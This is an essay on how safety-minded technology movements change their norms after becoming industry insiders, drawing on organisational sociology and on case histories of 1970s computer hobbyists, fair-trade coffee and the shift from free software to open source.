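# How safety-minded technology movements change their norms when they become industry insiders

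## When is a changed norm drift, and what do sociologists expect to cause it?

Some social movements try to change who may use a technology, who owns it, or how much danger its makers may impose on other people. They usually begin with little money and no say over the firms and agencies they criticise. A few succeed well enough that those firms hire their members and governments ask them for advice. This happened to hobbyists who wanted computers in private homes, to programmers who thought everyone should be free to copy and alter software, to computer security researchers, to biologists who worried about genetic engineering, and most recently to people who worried about advanced artificial intelligence (AI), many of whom now work for the companies that build it. Sociologists have asked for more than a century what happens to a movement's principles after this kind of success, mostly by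 studying political parties, trade unions and charities.

The March of Dimes, an American charity, is a small, clear case. It began in the 1930s as a movement to support medical research on polio, and mobilised thousands of volunteers over about twenty years. In the 1950s researchers found a vaccine. In *On Organizations and Oligarchies*, Tolbert and Hiatt retell what the sociologist David Sills found when he studied the crisis that followed. By then the movement had a full-time administrative staff, long-term contracts for its facilities and considerable skill in managing volunteers. Instead of disbanding, it began raising money to combat birth defects, a much broader goal that is unlikely ever to be completed. One can describe this as a charity protecting its staff's jobs or as one putting an unusually good network of volunteers to further use.

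An *insider* is a member of a movement who holds a post, contract or advisory role in the industry or government the movement set out to change. *Institutionalization* is the process by which a movement gains permanent organizations, paid staff, regular funding and recognized access to decisions. The March of Dimes institutionalized without its members becoming insiders, but in technology movements the two often happen at once. A *commitment* is a norm stated clearly enough that an outsider could tell whether the movement had kept it. "We will publish the source code of every program we sell" is a commitment, while "we will act responsibly" is too vague to count as one.

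*Norm drift* occurs when a movement's new position and incentives change its norms in ways that its original reasons do not justify. A change that suits the insiders is therefore not drift if those original reasons support it, nor is a bad decision that the incentives did not influence.

### Four explanations and their tests

Drift is one of four explanations for a changed norm. Suppose a group of biologists refuses to work with a pesticide maker because the pesticide kills bees, but ten years later the group works with the maker. The group may have *learned* from better trials that the pesticide never harmed bees, in which case new evidence justifies the change by the group's original reasons. *Circumstances may have altered* because farmers stopped spraying the pesticide when crops are in flower, so the same reasons now lead to a different conclusion. There may have been *turnover*, a change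 in a group's typical views caused by who joins and who leaves, with no individual changing their mind. This would happen if the founders retired and their successors never cared much about bees. Or the group may have *drifted*, dropping its refusal once the maker began to pay for its laboratory, even though the pesticide was still killing bees.

Learning is easiest to recognise when people have said beforehand what would change their minds. If the biologists wrote down which trial results would persuade them while they still had nothing to gain, and those results then came in, there is a strong case that they learned. Reasons that first appear in the announcement of the change deserve less trust. They may still be good reasons, since nobody foresees everything, but outsiders have no earlier statement from the group to check them against.

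The most useful test for drift is whether the insiders would have made the same change if it had lost them money, access or standing. Nobody can observe this directly, but one way to approximate it is to look at a run of changes rather than a single one. A group that is learning from evidence should sometimes revise its norms in ways that hurt its own insiders. If ten revisions in a row all make the insiders' lives easier, evidence is unlikely to explain all ten. Another way is to compare members who hold posts with members who don't, provided both started with the same aims and saw the same evidence.

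Support for a norm can fall because members change their minds or because new members replace old ones. Suppose a movement has 100 members, 80 of whom support some rule. Ten years later it again has 100 members, but only 50 support the rule. Sixty of the original members remain, of whom 45 supported the rule at the start and 43 do now. The 40 who left included 35 supporters, and the 40 who replaced them include 7. Changed minds therefore account for 2 points of the 30-point fall, and replacement accounts for 28. Someone who surveyed the movement only at the beginning and the end would wrongly conclude that many members had changed their minds. Separating the two causes requires following the same individuals over time, including those who leave.

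A change that came about through turnover may still be drift, because incentives can affect who stays. If an employer promotes those who find the rule silly and wears out those who insist on it, the incentives have changed the group's norms as surely as if they had changed each member's mind.

One can test whether altered circumstances justify a new norm by checking whether the original reasons, applied to the present facts, support it. It also helps to ask who altered the circumstances. A firm may say it has to relax a rule because competition has become fiercer, when its own entry into the market contributed to that. Even if the explanation is true, the firm may still be partly responsible for the fiercer competition.

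All four tests share a weakness. Their results depend on how broadly one states the movement's founding aim, and insiders have an interest in stating it broadly. The March of Dimes turned to birth defects after the polio vaccine. That change follows directly from its founding aim if the aim was to spare children from disabling conditions, but needs some other explanation if the aim was to defeat polio. The tests therefore work best on commitments in the strict sense, because these were put into words before anyone had a motive to stretch them.

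### Why organisations might pull their leaders away from the cause

The best-known and gloomiest prediction of drift is the "iron law" that Robert Michels set out in a 1911 book: "Who says organization, says oligarchy." Michels had joined the German Social Democratic party as a university student and held administrative posts in it for several years. He came to believe that its leaders were building an undemocratic machine while they rallied members with promises of equality and democracy, and he generalised that complaint into his law.

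As Tolbert and Hiatt lay out the argument, the process starts with growth. A large membership cannot find times and places to meet and make decisions, and when thousands do meet, they tend to pass by acclamation resolutions that smaller groups would have examined carefully. So members delegate. At first they do so reluctantly and set strict limits, but a delegate who must ask permission for everything is of little use, and members gradually relax the limits. Meanwhile, the organisation divides into specialised offices with their own rules. Only the people who run it daily understand how it works, and they understand it better the longer they stay. They become hard to replace because they have this knowledge and also control what members hear.

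Michels next explains why leaders who are able to ignore their members would want to. They live on their salaries, and losing their posts "would be a financial disaster". They therefore avoid anything that might provoke the state to punish or dissolve the organisation, even when the cause calls for it. Sociologists call this *goal displacement*, in which keeping an organisation going replaces its original aim. When members rebel, the leaders bring the heads of the rebellion into the inner circle, which leaves the rank and file with no one to organise them.

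Michels's evidence came largely from his own time in the party, and he was a disappointed man. His socialism had shut him out of an academic career in Germany, he moved to a post in Turin, and he ended as a supporter of Mussolini. This doesn't refute his law, but the law combines three claims that can be false independently: that control concentrates in few hands, that those few develop their own interests, and that the organisation's goals become more moderate as a result. Much of the later argument about Michels is over which of these claims a given case contradicts.

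Research on companies offers a test of the claim about interests. In 1932 the lawyer Adolf Berle and the economist Gardiner Means argued that shareholders in large American firms had become so numerous and scattered that managers could run the firms much as they liked, and in practice chose the directors who were supposed to oversee them. Tolbert and Hiatt point out that this argument closely resembles Michels's, and report that the evidence is mixed. Several studies found higher profits where a few owners held much of the stock, but others found no such relation. Paying managers in stock options, a popular remedy, has at best an uncertain link to how well firms perform. The problem is worse for a movement's members inside a company than for shareholders, because the movement has no vote.

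Max Weber, Michels's friend and mentor, described a related process less bitterly. He used the word charisma for the authority that followers grant to someone they think extraordinary, such as a prophet or a revolutionary. This authority depends on repeated proof, fits poorly with salaries and procedures, and is in danger whenever the leader dies or fails. The followers want their community to last, and the leader's close assistants want a secure living, so together they create offices, pay and rules for choosing a successor. Weber called this the *routinization of charisma*. Unlike Michels's account, it doesn't require anyone to exploit anyone else, because the followers want the routine too. Weber's account implies that the norms most at risk are those that depended on the founder's example, and that the risky moments are when the movement first pays staff and first replaces its leader.

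Philip Selznick shifted attention from what happens inside an organisation to the bargains it makes with outside groups. His 1949 book *TVA and the Grass Roots* studied the Tennessee Valley Authority, a federal agency that Congress created in 1933 to build dams, generate electricity and improve farming in a poor river valley. The agency emphasised working through local institutions, and in practice it handed most of its farm programme to the state agricultural colleges and their advisers, who were close to the organised and better-off farmers. This won the agency local support that protected its electricity programme, but it also gave its new partners power over its policy. The agency took their side against other federal bodies that served poorer farmers, and it backed away from a plan to keep broad strips of land around its reservoirs publicly owned.

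Selznick called this *co-optation*, which here means absorbing critics into an institution in a way that makes them less of a threat to it, sometimes in exchange for real influence. He distinguished two forms. In informal co-optation, an organisation quietly shares power with people strong enough to threaten it, as the Authority did with the farm interests. In formal co-optation, it gives people seats, titles and some of the administrative work but keeps control of decisions. The distinction is useful for studying insiders because critics who gain power may well change the institution, while those who get only titles mostly improve its reputation.

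Later scholars have disputed how well the Tennessee case fits the concept of co-optation. *Power Plays*, a historical reanalysis of the agency's early years, gives a larger role to conflicts within the New Deal and to domination. If that is right, co-optation explains less of the agency's course than Selznick thought, and the fight for control of the agency explains more. The concept remains valid, but the dispute shows how easily one side's defeat can be mistaken for co-optation.

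Money can affect a movement much as co-optation does, even when no one receives a seat. *Resource dependence* is reliance on another party for money, access or computing power, which makes that party harder to oppose. Evidence for this appears in *Organizations, External Resources, and Professionalization*, the University of Wisconsin–Madison's annotated reading list on movement organisations. In a 1986 study of the Black movement in the United States, Craig Jenkins and Craig Eckert found that money from elite patrons went mostly to moderate groups. A 2016 review by Catherine Corrigall-Brown concluded that funders of all kinds can steer movements towards less confrontational action and more bureaucratic forms.

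These two findings are compatible with two quite different processes. A funder may press a group to moderate its norms, or may choose groups that were already moderate and help them outgrow the rest. In the second process, as with turnover among people, the movement becomes milder because its makeup changes, even though every organisation keeps its norms.

### Keeping up appearances, and growing alike

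In 1977, John Meyer and Brian Rowan argued that organisations adopt many of their formal structures because the surrounding society regards them as proper. A personnel office or a planning department gives an organisation legitimacy, which helps it attract funds and customers whether or not the office improves the work. When the official structure gets in the way of the work, managers keep the policy on paper, staff carry on as before, and everybody avoids looking too closely. In schools, for example, officials check teachers' credentials with great care but seldom watch them teach.

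This gap between stated policy and actual conduct is called *decoupling*. It makes a change in written policy weak evidence of a change in conduct, which is a problem for any history of a movement's norms that relies on published documents. A firm can hire well-known critics, adopt their language and issue a strict policy without changing what its engineers do. Conversely, insiders who have lost an argument about the official policy may keep following the older, stricter one in their own work.

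In 1983, Paul DiMaggio and Walter Powell named three pressures that make organisations in the same field similar, even when similarity does not make them more efficient. The first is coercion by laws, funders and powerful partners. The second is imitation, which is strongest when people don't know what works and copy whoever looks successful. The third is professional, because people with the same training move between organisations and bring the same idea of how to do things properly. They expected that the more one organisation depended on another, the more it would come to resemble that organisation.

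A movement that founds or staffs a company faces all three pressures. It signs the usual contracts, hires managers from rivals and, when unsure what to do, looks at what other firms did. Its norms could move a long way towards the industry's without anyone deciding to give them up. But imitation and job changes can also carry norms in the other direction. If insiders establish a practice at one respected firm, it may spread to firms that no movement ever reached.

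### Movements that did not obey the iron law

The pessimistic view may have lasted so long partly because of how its supporters gathered evidence. McAdam, McCarthy and Zald, in *Social Movements*, group Weber, Michels and their followers into an "institutional school" and note that its members typically traced the history of one organisation at a time. Their subjects included a temperance union, an American campaign for old-age pensions, the American Communist Party and the Young Men's Christian Association. Such histories can show that goal displacement happens but not how often, because the organisations were not a random sample.

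In 1966, Zald and Roberta Ash made the classic objection to the idea that movement organisations inevitably grow conservative or come to pursue survival for its own sake. They argued that both outcomes are possible, but that an organisation responds to changes in public sentiment, to the other organisations in its movement, and to its own successes and failures. The article grew out of a seminar Zald taught in 1963. Garner (formerly Ash) and Zald recall in *Now We Are Almost Fifty!* (2012) that the seminar had concluded that movement organisations can vanish, decline, grow, split, merge, become more radical or become more democratic, depending on conditions.

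Some item on a list that long will fit any history, so the list explains little by itself. An explanation also needs the conditions under which these causes lead to drift, and studies of exceptions have found some of them. The best-known study is of the International Typographical Union, the American printers' union, which had two lasting rival parties and regularly voted its officers out. Seymour Martin Lipset, Martin Trow and James Coleman, who studied it after the Second World War, found that members could force issues to a referendum and elected their leaders directly. Union officials earned little more than printers, so losing office meant losing little income. Printers also worked odd hours, which led them to socialize with one another and keep talking about union politics. Tolbert and Hiatt observe that nobody can tell from one union how much each of these conditions mattered.

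Research on worker-owned cooperatives points to some of the same conditions. Joyce Rothschild-Whitt found that the cooperatives which stayed democratic kept pay differences small, rotated jobs and spread specialist knowledge among their members. They also refused to delegate important decisions. Few organisations can do that. Many American movements of the 1960s and 1970s tried to do without formal hierarchy and found that this made collective action very hard. *Revitalizing union democracy*, an article on American unions, argues that oligarchy in them depends on an outside factor, the country's labour law. If so, legislators and judges could change part of what looked like an inherent tendency of organisations.

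The most direct challenge to Michels comes from unions that had become conservative and then changed back. Scholars had long treated American unions as the standard illustration of his argument, so Voss and Sherman (2000), in *Breaking the iron law of oligarchy*, asked how some had changed back. They studied fourteen local unions in northern California, belonging to three national bodies, and interviewed 29 organisers and officials. Most of the locals existed to service members by negotiating contracts and handling grievances. Voss and Sherman measured how far each had shifted towards recruiting new workers and building a wider movement. They looked at how it divided its staff between servicing members and this newer work, what training it gave, and whether it used unfamiliar tactics such as public campaigns against corporations and alliances with community groups.

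About a third of the locals had made the change. A later summary, *What it Takes for Unions to Enlarge Their Mission* (Voss 2013), names three causes that had to occur together: a crisis that brought in new leaders, staff with experience in other social movements, and trained organisers and money from the international union. In every fully transformed local, at least half the staff had come from outside the union's own ranks. In the other locals, members clung to the services they were used to, and staff feared for their influence or their jobs, much as Michels would have predicted.

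The fourteen union locals show that goal displacement can be reversed, but not how common such reversals are, since all were in one region and belonged to internationals that were already pushing for change. The evidence on oligarchy is less clear, because several internationals forced the change from above, in some cases by taking over a local and installing new leaders. Michels had linked concentrated control to more conservative goals, but here the goals became more radical while control stayed concentrated or moved even further from the members. The locals recovered a bolder sense of purpose largely through turnover, which may also be how other movements lose theirs.

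### When industry adopts the movement's product

Parties and unions want members and votes, but a movement that promotes a technology wants people to use it, so industry can also respond by starting to make it. David Hess has developed the most useful account of what follows. *Technology- and Product-Oriented Movements* (Hess 2005) examined nutritional therapies, wind energy and open-source software. In such movements, campaigning groups and private firms work together from early on, which blurs the line between movement and industry before any large company arrives.

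Large established companies then tend to adopt the alternative product and redesign it to fit their existing products and systems. Several versions come to coexist, and the dispute shifts from whether society should have the technology to which version deserves the name. Hess calls these disputes "object conflicts". The more movement-minded groups defend one end of the range of designs, and the established firms defend the other. *Mobilized Publics, Science, and Technology*, Hess's summary of his own work, describes the usual result for American movements of this sort as a partial victory, in which the product spreads but loses some of what the founders wanted from it.

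On this account, a movement can lose a norm without any member betraying it, because the norm was built into the technology's design and somebody else changed the design. A campaigner for small, village-owned wind turbines may hold the same beliefs at sixty as she did at thirty, even though the wind farm near her home belongs to a utility.

Companies in an industry can also have conflicting interests. *Social Movements and Energy Democracy* (Hess 2018) describes how American electricity companies fought the spread of rooftop solar power while finance and technology firms invested heavily in it. Some utilities, however, embraced it. A movement may therefore find allies among companies whose interests run against those of the dominant ones. Such allies make the movement less dependent on any one firm, but they also have their own aims.

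In fair-trade coffee, this process changed a written standard. The fair-trade movement set out to get small farmers better terms than the world market gave them, mainly by labeling products whose producers and buyers had met certain conditions, as certified by an independent body. Jaffee (2012) used interviews with participants, documents and press coverage to study the movement's growing relationship with multinational coffee firms, above all Starbucks and Nestlé. He concludes that the movement partly succeeded in tying trade to social and moral obligations, but that large firms co-opted it. In movements that rely on certification, he finds, co-optation happens mainly through the weakening or dilution of standards. The label stays on the packet, but the company has to do less to earn it.

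The argument eventually became public. Fair Trade USA, the main American certifier, left the international fair-trade system at the end of 2011 and moved to certify coffee from large plantations as well as small farmers' cooperatives. The Nation's *The Brawl Over Fair Trade Coffee* reports that Equal Exchange, the country's oldest fair-trade coffee company, then bought a full-page newspaper advertisement addressed to the head of Green Mountain Coffee, the world's largest buyer of certified coffee. In it, Equal Exchange congratulated the firm on its past deeds and urged it to drop its support for Fair Trade USA.

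It is unclear whether the plantation rule was drift. Its defenders could say that hired plantation labourers are poor too, and that a movement for poor producers had always had reason to include them. Its critics could answer that the movement had promised to support small farmers who owned their own cooperatives, and that the change suited companies that buy coffee in bulk. The March of Dimes raised the same problem, with less money at stake. The cost test somewhat favours the critics, because the certifier and its largest customers both stood to gain from a bigger supply of certified coffee, but this does not prove that the defenders were wrong or insincere.

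### Six mechanisms and their traces

The theories and cases yield four mechanisms to look for: resource dependence, turnover, goal displacement and decoupling. The coffee label suggests a fifth, reinterpretation, in which people keep the wording of a commitment but count more and more conduct as meeting it. The sixth is competition. If a norm is expensive to keep, a firm that keeps it may fall behind one that doesn't, which puts pressure on its insiders even if no funder or employer asks anything of them. Several mechanisms can operate at once, so the last column of the table matters as much as the middle one.

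| Mechanism | What we should observe if it is at work | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Resource dependence | The norm weakens on the points that matter to the funder, employer or supplier, and it weakens after the dependence begins. Members with other sources of income keep it. | Insiders go on opposing the party that pays them, at real cost to themselves. |
| Competition | The norm weakens when a rival without it gains ground, and insiders give the rival as their reason. It holds where a law binds every firm. | The norm weakens just as much where there is no serious rival. |
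| Turnover | The group's average view moves while long-standing members answer as they always did. The shift follows bursts of hiring or resignations. | The same individuals give different answers from before. |
| Goal displacement | Leaders find a new aim when the old one succeeds or fails, and they protect the budget and the organisation's legal standing first. | The organisation shrinks, closes or risks its legal standing for the sake of the original aim. |
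| Reinterpretation of terms | The wording survives and the conduct that counts as meeting it widens. Members quarrel over definitions. | Insiders rewrite the commitment openly, or reject borderline cases that would have profited them. |
| Decoupling | The published policy stays strict, or becomes stricter, while daily practice does not follow. Outsiders rarely get to inspect. | Independent inspectors find that practice matches the policy. |

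## What happened to the ideals of the personal computing hobbyists?

In the early 1970s most computers belonged to governments, universities and large companies. To run a program, people often had to give it to an operator on punched cards and come back later for the results. Several groups around San Francisco Bay wanted to let ordinary people use the machines directly. Bob Albrecht's People's Computer Company in Menlo Park let anyone walk in and try one. The group complained in its first newsletter, in October 1972, that "Computers are mostly used against people instead of for people". Lee Felsenstein, an engineer with a past in Berkeley's radical politics, worked on Community Memory, a bulletin board used through public terminals around the Bay Area. The historical essay *Interactive Computing* (2025) groups both projects with Ted Nelson's self-published 1974 book, in which Nelson attacked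 the "priesthood" of experts who controlled computers and the knowledge of how they worked.

In January 1975, the small Albuquerque firm MITS launched the Altair 8800, a computer that hobbyists could order by post and build at home. Two months later, 32 people met in a Menlo Park garage and started the Homebrew Computer Club. Its first newsletter described a "spontaneous spirit of sharing" and plans to buy parts in bulk and cooperate on software (Homebrew Computer Club, 1975). At the end of that first meeting, one member held up a microprocessor chip, asked who could use it and gave it away.

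These groups wanted individuals to control their own computers and to share programs and designs freely. They also hoped cheap computing would act as a check on large institutions. *The Hobby Computer Culture* (2025), from the same series of essays, quotes several hobbyists on this last hope. Fred Moore, the draft resister who co-founded Homebrew, accused big companies of being "busy selling overpriced machines to each other". The magazine publisher Dave Bunnell compared computers to handguns and told readers, "It is your equalizer."

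Few of these ideals were commitments in the strict sense, because hardly anyone promised anything an outsider could check. Apple, which two Homebrew members founded in 1976, came closer to making such a promise when its early advertisements declared a philosophy of providing software for its machines "free or at minimal cost".

### The quarrel over Altair BASIC

BASIC was a programming language that beginners could learn. Bill Gates and Paul Allen, with help from Monte Davidoff, wrote a version for the Altair. MITS sold it and paid them a royalty of $30 to $60 a copy. In June 1975 a paper tape of an early version disappeared from a MITS demonstration in Palo Alto. Fifty copies turned up in a cardboard box at the next Homebrew meeting.

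MITS's pricing made copying BASIC more tempting. The company charged far less for BASIC when the customer also bought its memory boards, but those boards were unreliable. Robert Marsh, a Homebrew member, began selling a compatible board that worked better and cost slightly less. Many Altair owners bought a board from another supplier and borrowed a copy of BASIC.

In *An Open Letter to Hobbyists*, Gates (1976) wrote that fewer than 10% of Altair owners had bought BASIC and that the royalties made the time spent on it worth less than $2 an hour. He valued the computer time used at more than $40,000. He told the hobbyists, "Most directly, the thing you do is theft," and asked who could afford to do professional work for nothing.

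His letter also mentioned three man-years of work. If that means about 6,000 hours, the royalties came to less than $12,000, from at most 400 copies, at a time when MITS was shipping about a thousand computers a month. The 10% figure is harder to interpret. It covers all Altair owners, some of whom may never have used BASIC, so it doesn't measure what share of users had copied it.

Hobbyists also attacked Gates's $40,000 figure for computer time. Hal Singer, who edited a hobbyist newsletter, repeated a rumour that Gates had developed BASIC on a Harvard computer paid for by taxpayers. This was partly true, since Gates and Allen had done the early work on a Harvard machine funded by the Defense Department. Harvard officials were unhappy but found no policy that forbade it. Felsenstein said in 2008 that club members had regarded such valuations of computer time as "funny money". Gates had written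 about the value of the time, which was not necessarily what he or Allen paid for it.

Jim Warren, who edited the hobbyist magazine *Dr. Dobb's Journal*, took a more practical view. He argued that nobody would steal software that was free, or so cheap that buying it was easier than copying it. His example was Tiny BASIC, a stripped-down version of the language that Dennis Allison of Stanford had designed for the People's Computer Company. Allison published the design in September 1975, five months before Gates's letter, although people often describe it as the hobbyists' answer to him. The letter did prompt many more people to contribute. Readers wrote versions for their own machines and sent in so much code to share that the company's newsletter gave rise to *Dr. Dobb's Journal*. By the middle of 1976, there were versions for three of the leading microprocessors.

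Tiny BASIC was a partial answer to Gates's question about who would do professional work for nothing. Unpaid programmers had produced several working versions within months, but Allison's design handled only whole numbers, not text, and allowed just 26 single-letter variables. Altair BASIC did much more, but in a machine with four kilobytes of memory it left only 790 bytes for the owner's program, so a smaller language had advantages.

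One of the contributors, Li-Chen Wang, marked his code "copyleft, all wrongs reserved" as a joke about copyright notices. The free software movement, which formed later in reaction to proprietary software, took the idea seriously.

### How sharing came to look like theft

Swapping programs was common when the Altair appeared. Users of Digital Equipment Corporation's small computers shared a program library, and *Interactive Computing* reports that they contributed fifty programs to it in 1963. Most of the Altair's first buyers had already used machines of this sort. Digital made its money from hardware, so a copied program did not cost it a sale.

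The income of Altair BASIC's developers depended on the number of copies sold. Defenders of payment compared software to other goods sold by the copy. In September 1975 Bunnell, who then edited the MITS newsletter, asked how copying software differed from copying records or books. He later called the computer an equalizer. He saw no contradiction between giving individuals power against bureaucracies and charging those individuals for programs, which suggests that, from the start, hobbyists could believe in empowering individuals without believing that software should be shared freely.

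Gates's company, Microsoft, soon began to license BASIC to computer makers for a fixed fee, so that it was paid whether or not hobbyists copied the software. The fee was $31,200 for a later MITS machine, $21,000 for Apple and about $50,000 for Radio Shack. Felsenstein argued that the copying had helped Microsoft get these deals. He recalled that the chip maker National Semiconductor chose Microsoft's BASIC because everybody used it, and that everybody used it because they had copied it. Felsenstein was hardly a neutral witness, but his argument is plausible. The hobbyists' sharing may have helped Microsoft grow, and Microsoft later did more than anyone else to end that sharing.

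Buying programs became normal as people who did not want to write their own began to buy computers. Software products had hardly any market before the spreadsheet VisiCalc came out in 1979. Nooney's *The Apple II Age* follows the stories of VisiCalc, early commercial games, and utilities for cracking the copy protection on disks, which people now had to get past to keep copying programs.

Meanwhile, club members were starting firms. Steve Wozniak and Steve Jobs founded Apple, Harry Garland and Roger Melen founded Cromemco, and Marsh's memory boards became Processor Technology's business. Paul Terrell opened the Byte Shop in Mountain View and bought the first fifty Apple computers. These founders were unusual insiders because they built a new industry instead of taking jobs at IBM. Selling hardware didn't break the clubs' norms. Gates summed up the hobbyists' attitude as "Hardware must be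 paid for, but software is something to share."

The personal computing industry grew quickly. Calhoun reports in *The Microcomputer Revolution?* that a larger company bought MITS in May 1977 for about $6 million in stock, and that by about 1980 the industry was selling more than a billion dollars' worth of goods a year. *From ACS to Altair* (2025) points out that bicycles, cars and radio had followed the same pattern. In each case hobbyists developed an idea until they could sell it, small firms rushed into the market, and a few grew large enough to undercut the others.

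The clubs could not keep up. The Southern California Computer Society gathered about 8,000 members and planned a royalty-free library of programs that local branches would copy and distribute. *The Hobby Computer Culture* describes how the society fell apart as it fought its magazine's publisher in court and a swindler took thousands of dollars that members had pooled to buy equipment. The society disappeared in 1978. By then the ComputerLand chain was advertising help with assembly, repair and programming, which most people could have found only at a club in 1975.

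### Did the hobbyists fall from purity?

Scholars disagree about how much of an ideal the hobbyists had to lose. Fred Turner's *From Counterculture to Cyberculture* (2006) traces a continuous line from the 1960s counterculture to the computer industry through the writer Stewart Brand and the network around his *Whole Earth Catalog*. On this reading, a hobbyist could found a company without leaving the counterculture behind. The anthropologist Bryan Pfaffenberger argued more bleakly in 1988 that the personal computer "revolution" was not a revolution. If so, personal computers spread without fulfilling the hope that they would check large institutions.

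Other historians doubt that most hobbyists ever shared the radicals' aims. *Interactive Computing* argues that the counterculture was neither necessary nor sufficient for the personal computer. The Altair came from an Air Force veteran in Albuquerque and a magazine editor in New York, and orders arrived from all over the country. In a late 1976 survey by the magazine *BYTE*, 72% of the hobbyists who replied had at least a bachelor's degree, 99% were men, and their median income was $20,000, or about $123,000 in 2025 dollars. Even at Homebrew, which was more political than most clubs, Moore failed to interest most members in helping disabled people or protesting nuclear weapons.

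Kevin Driscoll and Laine Nooney have done the most to show that commerce was part of hobbyist computing from early on. Bunk's *Could Internet Culture Be Different?*, a review of Driscoll's book *The Modem World*, describes the dial-up bulletin boards that hobbyists and small entrepreneurs began to run in 1978. The boards combined volunteer work with small-scale capitalism, so their operators evidently did not have to choose between community and payment. The World Wide Web displaced the boards in the 1990s.

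*From Programming to Products* (Nooney, Driscoll and Allen, 2020) offers the best evidence on how the people in personal computing changed. Nooney and colleagues classified all 1,285 reader letters published between 1980 and 1984 in *Softalk*, a magazine for Apple II owners. The share of letters about programming fell from about a third in the first two years to about a tenth in the last two, as readers wrote instead about printers, databases and other products. The magazine's circulation was growing fast, and Nooney and colleagues think it grew mostly among people who had never been hobbyists.

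This looks like turnover, but the letters aren't enough to confirm it. Only about 7% of the writers appeared more than once, so there is almost no way to follow individuals over time. Nooney and colleagues also suggest that committed programmers may have started writing to more technical magazines instead. At least one reader did change. Tod Wicks of Palo Alto wrote in 1982 that he had bought his Apple as a toy, but that "instead of learning how to program, I bought programs to use".

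The few hobbyists who had held the radical ideals show little sign of having changed their minds. Albrecht's organisation was publishing free code after the software business had begun, and Felsenstein was still defending the copiers in 2008. They soon became a tiny minority among customers, most of whom had never agreed with them. It would not be safe to conclude that the hobbyists drifted from their ideals.

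### Which ideals also sold machines?

The ideals that survived best were those somebody could make money from. Individual ownership is the clearest example, since every sale put a computer in someone's hands, although it took a long time to reach most people. Only 8.2% of American households had access to a home computer in 1984, and 36.6% did in 1997. Programmability survived too. *'Today, Computers Should Interest Everybody'* notes that manufacturers marketed the computer as an endlessly reprogrammable machine that could perform feats nobody had yet imagined.

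Published expansion standards, which let any firm make parts that fit a computer, met more resistance at first. Ed Roberts, the head of MITS, called the makers of Altair-compatible boards "parasite companies". One of them, Howard Fullmer, named his firm Parasitic Engineering and later helped write the industry standard for these boards. MITS lost sales to these firms, but customers got better parts and rival computer makers could use the same boards. The norm survived because the firms that gained from it outnumbered MITS and stayed in business longer.

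Shared software also helped to sell machines, which is presumably why Apple advertised it, but sharing did not survive as the general rule because free programs threatened the income of new firms that sold only software. Computer makers could pay those firms for a licence instead. Community control had no commercial backers. A public terminal like Community Memory's let many people share one machine, the opposite of what manufacturers wanted. An ideal's survival therefore depended both on whether it helped to sell machines and on whether it cost another strong group of firms money.

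The same reasoning helps explain why companies later narrowed some of the surviving ideals. When Apple opened its App Store for the iPhone in 2008, owners could officially install only programs Apple had approved, and Apple took a share of each sale. Letting people install whatever they liked had once made a computer more attractive, but now it would have reduced the manufacturer's revenue. The New Yorker's review of Nooney's book, quoted by the bookseller Abbey's, remarks on "how much less personalizable our machines have become".

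Artificial intelligence may further reduce people's control over the computing they use. In Windows on Theory's *All Watched Over* (2026), an AI safety researcher recalls that the hobbyists of the 1970s wanted small, cheap machines to replace the giant ones, and observes that AI systems are instead growing larger and moving into bigger data centres. Laptop owners can still program their machines freely, but they have no such control over an AI model that runs on a company's computers.

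## What did free software keep and lose when it became open source?

The hobbyists who swapped programs in the 1970s did so by custom, and nothing obliged anyone to continue once people began to sell software. Richard Stallman, a programmer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, tried to give sharing a firmer basis. In 1983 he launched the free software movement, and in 1984 he began work on GNU, an operating system that anyone could copy and change. He supplied a moral argument for sharing and a licence that made it a legally binding commitment.

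The GNU Project's *What is Free Software?* defines a program as free if its users have four freedoms:

- Freedom 0: to run the program for any purpose.
- Freedom 1: to study how it works and change it.
- Freedom 2: to pass on copies.
- Freedom 3: to pass on changed versions.

Freedoms 1 and 3 require access to the source code, the text that programmers write and edit. The numbering starts at zero because the movement had three freedoms around 1990 and later added a more basic one in front of them.

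The argument for these freedoms is that when users don't control a program, its developer controls them through it, which makes the program "an instrument of unjust power". Stallman also values sharing as a form of solidarity. Neither argument depends on price. Anyone may sell a free program, and the GNU Project rejects any licence that forbids commercial use, so the movement welcomed business from the start.

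The GNU Project's *Free Software Is Even More Important Now* argues that programmers don't owe anyone a copy of a program, but that they mistreat people by giving them a copy without the four freedoms. This argument depends on the claim that a buyer's consent doesn't make such terms fair, which many programmers who like to share code have never accepted. Someone can value users' control over their software and still think it isn't wrong to sell a program without that control, since the buyer accepted the terms.

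### How copyleft turns copyright around

Copyright law forbids people to copy, change or distribute a program without the owner's permission. An author who wanted to share could give up the copyright, but then a firm could improve the program and sell the result without its source code. Copyleft, a word Li-Chen Wang had earlier put on his Tiny BASIC as a joke, prevents this. The author keeps the copyright and lets everyone distribute the program on condition that they pass on the same freedoms.

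Suppose Ana releases a photo editor under the GNU General Public License (GPL), the best-known copyleft licence. A firm adds a feature and sells the new version. It may charge what it likes, but it must offer its customers the source code, including the code for the new feature, under the GPL. Customers may then pass the new version on under the same terms. If the firm refuses to offer the source code, it loses Ana's permission to distribute her code, and she can sue for copyright infringement.

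Copyleft can also help insiders. The GNU Project's *What is Copyleft?* describes programmers who want to publish their improvements to a program when their employers want to make the improved version proprietary. When the employer learns that it can legally distribute that version only as free software, it usually releases it rather than throw it away. The GNU Project says its C++ compiler exists for this reason. It doesn't say how many such cases there have been, but the mechanism is plausible and doesn't require the employer to share the programmer's values.

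Some free licences, such as the BSD and Apache licences, are permissive and let a firm build a proprietary product from the code. The GNU Project considers these licences ethical but prefers copyleft.

### A new name, aimed at the Fortune 500

In January 1998 the browser company Netscape announced that it would publish its source code. A few programmers and advocates met in California early the next month to decide how to use the publicity. One of them was Eric Raymond, whose essay *The Cathedral and the Bazaar* had argued that open collaboration produces better software. The group adopted the term "open source", which Christine Peterson, the head of a technology think tank, had thought of that week.

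The people who introduced the term "open source" have given different accounts of what was wrong with "free software". Peterson, in *How I coined the term 'open source'*, says that newcomers thought "free" referred to price, and that the objection to the term was not political. Raymond (2000), in *The Origins of 'Open Source'*, agrees that the word was ambiguous but thinks its association with communism and hostility to intellectual property did more damage. He calls the new term part of "a marketing campaign" directed at the executives of America's 500 largest companies. The Open Source Initiative (2006), in its own history, says the group wanted a label distinct from the philosophical and political term "free software". Raymond and Bruce Perens founded the Initiative (OSI) in February 1998 to define and promote the new term.

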